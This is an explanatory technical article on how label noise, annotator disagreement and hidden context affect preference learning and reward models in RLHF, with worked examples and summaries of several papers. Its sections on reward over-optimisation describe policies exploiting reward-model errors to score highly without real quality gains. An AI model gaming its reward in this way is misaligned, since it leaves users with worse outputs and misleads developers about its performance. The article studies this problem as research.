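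The length example with 10 percent noise meets these conditions. A model that scores only quality ranks every pair correctly, and no flip rate exceeds 20 percent. As α grows, the loss gets closer to a count of the labels that the model contradicts. The correct model contradicts 10 percent of them and the model that points 14 degrees off contradicts 14.7 percent, so the symmetric loss is lower for the correct one. The lasting error of 7.8 percent therefore comes from the noise, the linear model and the loss together.

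The theorem identifies the best model but doesn't show that training will find it. When training starts, the margins are near zero, where tanh is almost linear, so the first update compares averages and points 14 degrees off, like the others. The theorem applies in the limit of large α, where the loss becomes a multiple of the 0-1 loss, which gradient descent can't minimise directly.

The requirement of zero clean loss is also strict. If no available model ranks every pair correctly, the factors 1 − 2ε(x) can change which model is best, because they give less weight to pairs with high flip rates.

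The experiments provide little evidence about annotation errors. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, Muslimani and colleagues trained reward models on 1,429 lap comparisons, and the new loss produced faster laps than cross-entropy (270.7 seconds against 277.7). The labels came from recorded lap times, so they contained no annotation errors. The researchers think cross-entropy did worse because pairs that the one-feature reward model couldn't fit dominated its training.

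### Small errors in near-certain preferences

Even a few patterned errors can matter when preferences are close to certain. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) studies how the probabilities in a Bradley-Terry model depend on one another. Suppose response A beats C 99 percent of the time and B beats C 98 percent of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these figures predicts that A beats B 67 percent of the time, even if no judge has compared the two.

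A small error in a trained model's estimate of A's chance against C can greatly change its prediction for A against B. If the model puts A's chance against C at 98.01 percent, the predicted chance that A beats B falls to 50 percent. At 99.99 percent, it rises to 99.5 percent (the paper prints 96 percent, but its formula gives 99.5). Near certainty, a tiny change in probability corresponds to a large change in score. Raising A's chance against C from 98.01 to 99.99 percent widens the score gap between them from 3.9 to 9.2.

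Label flips can cause such shifts, and the outcome again depends on their pattern. If 2 percent of all labels are flipped at random, A beats C in 97.0 percent of the recorded comparisons and B beats C in 96.1 percent. The model still ranks A above B, giving A a 57 percent chance of beating B. If the same flip rate affects only the comparisons of A with C, the dataset contains fewer wrong labels, but the model gives A a 40 percent chance against B and so reverses their order.

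Xu and Kankanhalli prove that any smooth model that predicts preferences from score differences has this sensitivity, so replacing the logistic function with a similar one wouldn't remove it. But if all values of the two known probabilities were equally likely, a small change in one would change the third by more than twice as much in only about 7 percent of cases, and by more than ten times as much in about 0.3 percent. These cases require two strong preferences that nearly cancel, as when A and B are both far better than C. Direct comparisons of A with B would also make the model less dependent on their results against C.

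## Can errors be told apart from genuine disagreement?

Every guarantee described so far compares the learned model with a true label, a true preference probability or a true reward. When people want different things, someone has to decide what "true" means. Ordinary preference data can't settle this, because mistakes and real disagreement can produce the same labels.

### One percentage with several explanations

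Suppose a huge number of people each compare responses A and B once, and 60 percent pick A. Perhaps 60 percent really prefer A, and nobody made a mistake. But if 70 percent prefer A and random flips reverse a quarter of the labels, A's recorded share is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25, which is also 60 percent. A's share is again 60 percent if everyone prefers A and flips reverse 40 percent of the labels. Any flip rate from zero to 40 percent fits the data, each with a different true preference, and collecting more labels doesn't narrow that range if each person still gives only one.

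*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) also considers people who have no preference but have to choose anyway. If 20 percent prefer A and the other 80 percent guess, A again gets 60 percent. Saravanan, Salla and Kota prove that if two explanations predict the same single labels, any test that uses only those labels must be wrong at least half of the time under one of the explanations.

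A developer's best response depends on why the labels disagree. Saravanan and colleagues suggest cleaning the labels if they contain errors, personalising the model if people have lasting differences, and asking for more information if many people have no preference. The right loss also depends on the explanation. In this example, robust DPO learns a score gap of 0.41 if the developer assumes that no labels were flipped and 0.85 if the developer assumes that 25 percent were. At an assumed 40 percent, the gap grows without limit.

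### Asking the same person twice

Repeated labels can rule out some of these explanations. The table shows how often one person would give different answers on two occasions, and how often two people would disagree. It assumes that flips and guesses are independent each time.

| Explanation for A's 60 percent | One person changes their answer | Two people disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 60/40 split, no errors | 0% | 48% |
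| 70/30 split, 25% flips | 37.5% | 48% |
| Everyone prefers A, 40% flips | 48% | 48% |
| 20% prefer A, 80% guess | 40% | 48% |

Saravanan and colleagues prove that the difference between these two rates measures persistent disagreement. A vote for A counts as +1 and a vote for B as −1, and each person's votes are averaged over many hypothetical repeats. The variance of these averages across people is exactly twice the difference between the two rates. This variance is 0.96 in the first row and zero in the third.

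Repeats can't separate every case. A 72/28 split with 28 percent flips would give almost exactly the same figures as the last row. Letting people abstain would distinguish the two, since 80 percent would abstain in the last row's case and nobody would in the other.

The method also assumes that a person's two answers are independent, given their stable preference. Someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it, which can make a mistake look like a stable preference. A rater who always picks the longer response will also be consistent, so repeating a question can't show whether a stable judgement is a good one, as Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge. A changed answer isn't always an error either, because under the Bradley-Terry model anyone with a mild preference will sometimes choose differently.

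For a single comparison with the parameters from the simulations, the guarantee requires about 36,000 single labels and 9,000 repeated pairs of labels to choose the right action with 95 percent confidence. In the simulations, 512 single labels and at most 64 of each richer kind were enough, but all the data were synthetic. Since real datasets often have one label per comparison, a developer would have to combine results across many comparisons and assume that those comparisons have something in common.

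People rarely score the same response twice, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found some who had in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot responses. They examined 44 cases in which one person had scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One annotator scored a routine reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100.

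The researchers classified 57 percent of the inconsistent answers as non-attitudes, answers from people with no real opinion. Another 32 percent were judgements that people seemed to have constructed on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 points and later at 54, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive. These percentages exclude consistent answers, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset. They also depend on how the researchers read each case.

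Inconsistent raters may also err in a particular direction. In PluriHarms, where people rate the harmfulness of prompts on a scale from 0 to 100, the less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. The scale could explain part of this, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

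### Comparing several people

In 1979, Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate people's error rates without knowing the right answers. Suppose three raters label many pairs of responses and make errors independently, at rates of 10, 20 and 40 percent. The first two will agree on 74 percent of pairs, the first and third on 58 percent, and the second and third on 56 percent. If all three do better than chance, and their error rates don't depend on which response is better, those agreement rates are enough to recover the error rates.

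Estimating the rates of more general errors requires at least three labels per item. *InstanT* (2023), a paper on learning from partly labelled data, reproduces a proof that two are not enough. The unknowns are how often the first response is better, the error rate when it is, and the error rate when it isn't. Two labels from equally reliable raters give only two independent figures: how often both favour the first response, and how often they differ. A third label provides the missing figure. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) reaches a similar result. Both results require the labels to be independent given the true answer.

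This approach assumes that each pair has one true label. Suppose two raters like short answers and always agree, while a third prefers detail and disagrees with them on 40 percent of pairs. The method estimates an error rate of zero for the first two and 40 percent for the third, even if the third reported their own preference correctly every time.

With expert labels, developers can estimate the noise rate without inferring the truth from agreement among annotators. If an expert checks a random sample of 500 pairs and contradicts the recorded label on 100, the estimated noise rate is 20 percent. This works well if the developer wants the model to learn the expert's judgement, as might be the case for drug doses. For a choice between two poems, the contradictions may only show that the expert's tastes differ from the annotators'.

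A developer could also estimate the flip rate by assuming a particular model of preferences. In the earlier example of random flips, A beats B in 68 percent of labels, B beats C in 68 percent and A beats C in 76.5 percent. If the clean preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the flips are random, only a flip rate of 20 percent fits these figures. But a population that makes no errors can produce the same figures if 59.5 percent rank the responses in the order ABC, 8.5 percent ACB, 8.5 percent BAC and 23.5 percent CBA. The estimate of 20 percent therefore assumes that everyone shares the same scores.

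### How RE-PO estimates reliability

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025; appeared at ICLR 2026) applies Dawid and Skene's approach to language models. It assumes that every comparison has a hidden noise-free label. Each annotator has their own reliability η, the probability that their label matches the hidden one, and their noise rate is 1 − η.

Since neither the noise-free labels nor the reliabilities are known, the method uses expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating hidden quantities and updating the model. If the policy gives the recorded label a probability p, the confidence that this label is correct is

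w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).

Training then uses the recorded label with weight w and the opposite label with weight 1 − w. The annotator's new reliability is the average confidence over their labels. In practice, RE-PO updates both the policy and the reliabilities a little after each small batch of data.

For an annotator with an estimated reliability of 90 percent, the formula gives these values:

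| Policy's probability for the label | Confidence in the label | Push towards it, DPO | Push towards it, RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 69% | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 5% | 32% | 0.95 | 0.27 |

Cao and colleagues write that when confidence in a label is low, training turns towards the opposite label. With the DPO loss, their formulas imply that this happens only if the annotator's reliability is below 50 percent. Above that, the method still pushes towards the low-confidence label, but less strongly. The method in effect maximises the noisy likelihood from the discussion of corrected losses, but learns the flip rate during training instead of fixing it in advance.

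Under the convergence theorem, the estimated reliability approaches the true one from any starting value between 0 and 1. But the theorem assumes unlimited data and a policy that already predicts the noise-free preferences perfectly. It also requires some of those preferences to differ from 50/50, because flipping labels does not change an even split. With the policy fixed, the likelihood has a single peak at the true reliability, and the updates move the estimate towards it.

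The 60 percent example shows why the theorem needs a perfect policy. Suppose the true split is 70/30 and 25 percent of labels are flipped. With a policy that predicts 70 percent, RE-PO correctly estimates reliability at 75 percent. With one that predicts 60 percent, the estimate is 100 percent, and with one that predicts 90 percent, it is 62.5 percent. All three combinations fit the labels equally well. The theorem takes one of the two unknowns as given, so it doesn't solve the identification problem.

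The experiments are more encouraging, at least for random flips. Cao and colleagues treated GPT-4o's labels as correct, added noise to copies of a dataset, and found that the estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones. In the main experiments the data didn't identify annotators, so the method estimated one reliability for the whole dataset. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the responses, RE-PO raised the length-adjusted win rate of a DPO-trained Mistral-7B model from 28.5 to 35.5 percent with a starting reliability of 0.9. But starting at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99 gave about 31 percent, although under the theorem's assumptions the starting value shouldn't affect the final estimate.

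Cao and colleagues also tried the method on MultiPref, which has labels from 227 known annotators. The method gave most annotators reliabilities close to 1 but scored some much lower, and the win rate of a Llama-3-8B model rose from 36.7 to 41.1 percent. They describe the low-scoring annotators as noisy, but those annotators might instead have had unusual tastes, and a win rate judged by one language model can't show which is true.

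### Is the disagreement useful information?

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied why annotators disagree in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They excluded pairs where all the annotators saw a tie or only a slight difference, and found opposing preferences in 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs. They then read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes of disagreement. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages for the causes total more than 100.

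| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

Two other causes, both concerning refusals, each appeared in at most 5 percent of pairs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. Their evidence suggests that there are often sensible reasons to disagree, but it can't show how often annotators acted on them. The researchers inferred causes from the text, and their list has no category for careless clicks. The last row counts mistakes in the responses, which some annotators may have missed or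 thought unimportant.

Reward models can hide these disagreements. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's combined ratings. Its scores for the two responses in a pair differed by an average of 1.57 when annotators agreed and 1.22 when they were divided. Training on every individual rating didn't solve the problem. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses the share of annotators who prefer a response as the training target, so a pair on which three of four annotators prefer A gets a target of 75 percent.

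### Hidden context and the Borda count

Hidden context is information that affects people's judgements but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's income, mood or instructions. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that ordinary Bradley-Terry training handles hidden context much as a voting rule called the Borda count would. A response's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the other responses. The response with the highest Borda count gets the highest score if data are unlimited, every pair is compared equally often and the model can assign any scores.

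This can overrule the majority even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose 60 percent of people rank three responses A, B, C and 40 percent rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A is the first choice of most people and beats each of the others head to head, but B has the highest average win rate. The fitted Bradley-Terry scores predict that B beats A 58 percent of the time, but only 40 percent of people prefer B to A. Random flips don't change the order of the average win rates, so correcting for them would still leave B ranked first.

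People can also exploit this rule. If the 60 percent pretended to prefer C to B, the averages would become 60 percent for A, 50 percent for C and 40 percent for B, and A would win. These labels would be deliberately false, so a model of random label flips would not describe them.

Neither the majority's choice nor the Borda count reflects how strongly people feel. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), everyone values the first of two responses at 0.5. Ninety percent of people slightly prefer the second, valuing it at 1, while the other 10 percent find it offensive and value it at −10. The second response's average value is −0.1, lower than the first's, but DPO favours it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

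Some apparent noise comes from hidden context that developers could have recorded. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset combines labels from people who chose the more helpful response with labels from people who chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on both sets of labels preferred the harmful response 25 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the model trained only on the harmlessness labels.

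They then trained a model that predicts a range of scores for each response and judged responses by the low end of that range. This reduced the failure rate to 13 percent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68 to 66 percent. The method did not require knowing which instructions each annotator had received. But a wide range shows only that the labels conflict, and random errors can widen it too.

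### When one true answer is good enough

Many judgements have a right answer. The earlier advice that cooked rice keeps for two weeks in the fridge would be wrong even if 40 percent of annotators preferred it. Ghafouri and colleagues criticise standard practice, but they accept that treating disagreement as random error is reasonable if people understand the criterion in the same way, hold stable views and can express them through the task. They think many comparisons with a clear difference in quality meet these conditions.

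Cao and colleagues give an example where calling a label wrong seems fair. A prompt asked for a single number to classify a text about a film. One response gave the right number and a short explanation, while the other gave the same number followed by a long series of unrelated questions and answers. The dataset recorded the second as better, and RE-PO's confidence in that label was 4 percent.

Ignoring hidden differences also has some theoretical support. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary training ranks responses by their average value if these differences add an independent random amount to each response's value, with every amount drawn from the same well-behaved distribution. This assumption might hold for passing moods, but it wouldn't hold for a response that most people like and a minority finds offensive.

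Safety judgements fall somewhere in between. One annotator in PluriHarms rated instructions for overriding a reactor's safety systems at 100 for harmfulness and a reworded version at 0, which a difference in values is unlikely to explain. But people also disagree sincerely about when a chatbot should refuse. A developer can settle these disagreements with a rule, such as refusing whenever some users think the model should. A label that breaks the rule then counts as an error, even if the annotator meant it. This can work if annotators know the rule, but the developer's policy then determines the true label, which is no longer a fact about people's preferences.

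### What should a theory bound?

These views call for different measures of error, and identification matters much more for some than for others. Take a model that predicts a 60 percent preference for A in the first example:

| Measure | 60/40 split, no errors | 70/30 split, 25% flips | Everyone prefers A, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Error in the predicted share | 0 points | 10 points | 40 points |
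| People whose preference it gets wrong | 40% | 30% | 0% |

If the goal is to match a single true answer or the majority's choice, a theory should bound the pairwise error, as Im and Li's does. The developer doesn't need to tell errors from genuine disagreement as long as the errors don't change which response the majority prefers. But for a model that gives each response one score, the bound also has to allow for the Borda effect. In the earlier three-response example, ordinary training ranks one of the three pairs against the majority even with unlimited clean data. The model has the capacity to match the majority on all three pairs, since the order A, B, C would do so. The mismatch comes from the way the loss combines people's preferences.

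If the goal is to predict what share of people prefer each response, the theory should bound the error in the predicted probabilities. With only one label per comparison, no training method can guarantee an error below a certain limit. In the example, the true share could be anywhere from 60 to 100 percent, so even the safest prediction, 80 percent, could be wrong by 20 points.

A developer who wants to serve individuals would need a bound on the error for each person, averaged over the people who will use the model. When people genuinely split 60/40 between two responses, a single ranking can't get below 40 percent error without information about the user. If the goal is the greatest average benefit, the suboptimality gap is a suitable measure only after someone has decided how to compare one person's gain with another's loss. The guarantee for robust DPO assumes that everyone shares one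 reward, so it doesn't require that decision.

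## Does accuracy on new comparisons tell us how the trained model will behave?

Even for questions with one right answer, developers want a preference model mainly to train a good policy. The policy can be bad even if the preference model ranks almost every new pair correctly, because training moves the policy towards the highest-scoring responses, and some of those score highly only because the preference model overrates them.

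Suppose a prompt has 100 possible responses, which form 4,950 pairs. One reward model ranks the worst response first and orders the other 99 correctly. It misranks the 99 pairs that contain the worst response, so its pairwise error is 2 percent. A second reward model has the same pairwise error, but the 99 pairs it misranks are all between middling responses. A developer who always takes the highest-scoring response gets the worst response with the first model and the best with the second.

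The damage depends on how hard the developer optimises. In best-of-n sampling, a policy generates n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If the n responses are drawn at random from the 100, the first reward model picks the worst response 2 percent of the time when n is 2, 10 percent when n is 10, and 50 percent when n is 50. Pairwise error is the failure rate when n is 2, but policy training is more like choosing among a great many responses.

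Pairwise error is a better guide when a reward model's mistakes are small and evenly spread. If the true rewards are normally distributed and the reward model adds an independent, normally distributed error to each, best-of-n achieves the same share of the improvement that perfect scores would give for every n. By direct calculation, that share is cos(π × pairwise error), which is 95 percent at a pairwise error of 10 percent, 81 percent at 20 percent and 59 percent at 30 percent.

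### Reward over-optimisation

Real reward models don't behave this well when a policy is optimised against them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard and had it label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these. They then optimised against the smaller models, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold-standard model's score.

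The gold score rose at first and later fell, although the smaller model's own score kept rising. Write D for the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The change in gold score roughly followed

D(a − bD) for best-of-n, and D(a − b log D) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants fitted to each reward model. Larger reward models had smaller values of b, so their gold scores peaked later and higher.

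The labels in this experiment contained no noise, because the response with the higher gold score was always labelled as the preferred one. Over-optimisation can therefore happen without wrong labels. Independent bell-curve errors can't explain the fall in gold score, since they would only make it rise more slowly than expected. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better among the training responses, the reward model may still give longer answers higher scores when the extra length no longer helps.

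They also found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation about equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. That would make performance on new comparisons a useful guide to the trained model's behaviour. But these reward models shared an architecture and a source of labels, so they probably made similar kinds of mistakes, unlike the two reward models in the example with 100 responses.

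Over-optimisation also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

### One chance label on a rare response

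Noise does the most damage where comparisons are scarce. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) constructed a problem with three possible responses, in which most of the data covers the best response and very little covers a bad one. For a dataset of any size, DPO, IPO and several related methods have about a 10 percent chance of producing a policy whose reward is more than 0.15 below that of the best policy, on a scale from 0 to 1.

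The model ranks the bad response wrongly because the response won a single comparison by chance, with no other label to correct it. If the response is one point worse, randomly flipping 20 percent of labels raises the chance of such a win from 27 to 36 percent. If one comparison in 10,000 involves the bad response, ranking it wrongly adds only 0.01 percentage points to pairwise error.

A good response can also lose a comparison by chance. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that this can make a policy worse even if it was the best available before training. The penalty for moving away from the reference policy does not reliably prevent either failure, because a small overall divergence can still include a harmful change. Their results also cover χPO, the pessimistic method that SquareχPO builds on. They don't contradict its guarantee, which assumes that the initial policy generated the comparisons.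 Developers often use comparisons of other models' responses instead.

### Do more accurate reward models train better policies?

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) compared reward models' accuracy on RewardBench with the quality of the policies optimised against them and found only a weak relationship. Using different prompts in the accuracy and policy tests could weaken it further.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can still give the policy very little guidance. In reinforcement learning, the policy learns to produce responses that score above its current average, so it learns very little if all the responses it is likely to produce have nearly the same score. The reward variance measures how much these scores differ. It is the variance of the scores over responses drawn from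 the policy, and it equals half the average squared score difference between two such responses.

The training time needed for a given improvement is provably at least of the order of the initial reward variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this lower bound. When the policy has a separately adjustable number for every response, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can provably take arbitrarily longer than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong. The inaccurate model can be faster because it gives a single good response a much higher score than the rest.

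In their main experiment, the large reward model ArmoRM defined the true reward, and the policy was Pythia-2.8B. The researchers trained five reward models on different mixtures of data. Some comparisons involved the policy's own responses, and the rest came from the UltraFeedback dataset. They also made a version of the true reward with its scores squeezed together but in the same order. The table shows five of the seven reward signals, rescaled to be comparable.

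| Reward signal | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the trained reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. With longer training, this advantage faded, and the true reward could start to fall.

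After one pass on UltraFeedback, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward signals, one of them designed to be accurate but slow, so the negative figure is not a general rule, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge. In a further test of publicly available reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's own score the most, but the model was too inaccurate to raise the true reward equally well. The best reward model also differed between policies, and a single accuracy figure cannot reflect that.

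### What label noise does to the separation

Razin and colleagues did not test noisy labels, but we can estimate part of their effect with the flip formula. In the earlier example with a 90 percent preference, flipping 20 percent of the labels shrinks the ideal score gap from 2.20 to 1.05. If the policy produces both responses equally often, the reward variance falls from 1.21 to 0.27. If nothing else changed, the minimum training time would rise by a factor of about 1.6.

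Rescaling the rewards can undo much of this. Multiplying every score by the same number restores the variance without affecting accuracy, and developers often normalise scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also point out that Adam, the usual training algorithm, is insensitive to the scale of the loss. They expected rescaling to have little effect in their own runs, most of which had no penalty for moving away from the initial policy. With such a penalty, smaller scores matter because they give the penalty more relative weight.

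Rescaling can't remove the errors that come from having too few labels. Suppose that, with clean labels, real differences in quality account for 80 percent of the variance in scores among close responses, and sampling error accounts for the rest. Randomly flipping 20 percent of the labels multiplies the real differences by 0.6, and so their variance by 0.36, but leaves the sampling error about the same. Real differences then account for only 59 percent of the variance. After rescaling, a developer who checked only the reward variance would see nothing wrong, but about two-fifths of that variance is error, and training will optimise the policy for that error as readily as for real quality.

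### Three theories from 2026

Three recent results concern the step from rewards to policy. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, analyse how well a policy trained on some prompts performs on others. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the difference between the score a developer measures and the true one. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September, derives an upper limit on the true reward achievable with a given number of comparisons.

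| Theory | What tightens the guarantee | Where label noise enters |
|---|---|---|
| Policy on new prompts | More prompts | Nowhere |
| Measured against true score | More prompts and sampled responses, a better reward model | Through the reward model's squared error |
| Gain from comparisons | More comparisons | Through a constant in the lower limit |

**Policy on new prompts.** Li, Yi and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and that the policy is log-linear, as in the theory of robust DPO. They use algorithmic stability, which measures how much the trained policy's results would change if one training prompt were different. If the change is very small, the policy's results on the training prompts are a reliable guide to its results on new ones.

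The main assumption, feature coverage, is that the features of any response to any prompt lie almost entirely in directions along which the training responses vary, with a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n for n prompts. The suboptimality gap is then at most of order n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors, so quadrupling the number of prompts roughly halves the bound. The number of features does not affect this rate, but the constant factor can be huge if the training responses vary only slightly in some direction.

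The theorem also covers training by gradient steps. After T steps, plain gradient ascent adds a term of order T^(−1/4), and the stochastic version, which needs less computation per step, adds one of order T^(−1/8). With n = 1,000 prompts, reducing these terms to n^(−1/2) takes about a million steps of the plain version or a trillion of the stochastic one.

This result does not account for label noise because it assumes the developer has the correct reward for every response. The gradient of the training objective is a matrix times the difference between the true weights and the current ones, so it is zero at the true weights on any set of prompts. If the weights came from noisy comparisons, training would move the policy towards those weights instead, and more prompts would bring it closer to the best policy for the wrong reward. Li, Yi and colleagues conclude that RLHF can generalise from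 "limited feedback", by which they mean few prompts, not few or unreliable labels.

Tang, Chen and He allow for errors in the reward model. In their setup, a developer tests a policy on n prompts with K responses each, scores the responses with the reward model and subtracts the usual penalty. The difference between the resulting score and the true score has three parts.

The sampling error comes from the limited number of prompts and responses. With probability 1 − δ it is at most

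(1 + 2βτ) · (√(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nK))).

Developers estimate the penalty from the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference policy's. They often cap extreme values of this logarithm at ±τ, where τ is the clipping threshold, to keep training stable. With 10,000 prompts, four responses per prompt, β = 0.1 and τ = 5, the sampling error is at most 0.04 with 95 percent confidence, for rewards between 0 and 1.

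The clipping error is the average amount the cap cuts off, multiplied by β, and more data doesn't reduce it. Raising the cap reduces this error but increases the sampling error.

The remaining part, reward shift, is at most C · √L, where L is the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution and C measures how far the policy has moved from that distribution. Suppose 1 percent of the training responses were padded with fake references, and the trained policy writes such answers half of the time. C is then about 5. If the reward model's only mistake is to give these answers a 1 when they deserve a 0, L is 0.01 and the bound is 0.503. The actual error is 0.5, so the bound is nearly exact in this case. Only about 2 percent of pairs drawn from the training distribution contain a padded answer, so the pairwise error would again be about 2 percent.

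These formulas hold for a policy fixed before the test. Tang, Chen and He use PAC-Bayes theory for a policy chosen using the test results, which adds a larger error term the more the choice depends on the data. Picking the best of 100 saved versions of a policy raises the sampling error in the example from about 0.04 to 0.07, but does not change the form of the other two parts.

Wrong labels can affect this bound only through L, and Tang, Chen and He don't derive L from the number or quality of the labels. They note that a developer usually can't observe L from comparisons. L also doesn't match pairwise error, since random flips can shrink the score gaps, and so raise L, without changing the order of any pair. Adding the same amount to every score for one prompt also raises L, although it doesn't change which policy is best.

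**Gain from comparisons.** The theory in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* treats responses as random draws whose true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. A developer has M comparisons and lets the policy move at most K away from the reference policy, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. A fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. The average gain in true reward is then at most

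s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The data limit how good the policy's response can be because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the developer knows nothing about the rest. At best, the policy picks the top one of the roughly 2pM relevant responses in the data. The highest of many draws from a bell curve grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. With M = 300,000 and p = 0.001, the limit is 3.6 standard deviations, and ten times as many comparisons would raise it to 4.2. The formula also suggests setting K to about log(pM), because going further risks over-optimisation for no gain.

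This upper limit is the same for noisy and perfect labels, so we can't use it to predict how much noise reduces the gain. The matching lower limit guarantees that some dataset and reward model achieve a gain of the same form, with a constant that depends on the amount of Bradley-Terry randomness in the labels. The proof compares every pair within a set of √(2M) responses. With M = 300,000 comparisons, each of about 770 responses gets about 770 labels, so the errors average out.

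Real datasets rarely repeat responses like this. Even with the repetition, the noise averages out slowly in the proof. By direct calculation, at roughly the noise level of the study's experiment, the estimated loss from noise falls below one standard deviation only beyond 10³⁵ comparisons. The theorem still holds for smaller datasets, but with a far weaker constant.

The experiment therefore tests the formula outside the conditions that justify it. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels, and each response appeared in just one comparison. The researchers trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-n with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For each reward model, they recorded the highest average true reward across all values of n.

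For the smallest reward model, the predicted √(log M) curve explained 99.2 percent of the variation without noise and 95.1 percent with 33.6 percent of the labels flipped. With the flipped labels, plain log M fitted slightly better, at 95.4 percent, but the difference was too small to mean much. The researchers tested noise on the two smaller reward models but not on the largest.

The trend could persist even if noise lowered the reward at every dataset size, because the researchers fitted the curve's height and slope separately for each setting. Finding the best n also required the true reward, which developers don't have. The experiment selected or reweighted existing responses without training a policy, and a trained policy might have found new ways to exploit the reward model.

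### Errors that choose the next data

All three theories take the comparisons or the reward as given. In online training, however, new comparisons come from the current policy's responses, so mistakes in one round affect which responses judges see in the next.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton used their formula to estimate the benefit. If the policy covers a total distance D in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score is b · D · log k higher than with a single round. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round can be added. New comparisons help because they cover the responses the policy has started to produce. They don't improve the part of the formula that depends on a, which reflects errors spread evenly over all responses. Independent noise in the rewards is an error of this kind, so repeated rounds alone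 wouldn't remove its effect.

Online training also corrects the reward model faster when it overrates a response than when it underrates one. The policy produces an overrated response more often, so judges compare it more often and correct labels soon outnumber the wrong ones. But the policy stops producing a good response that the reward model underrates, so judges rarely see it again.

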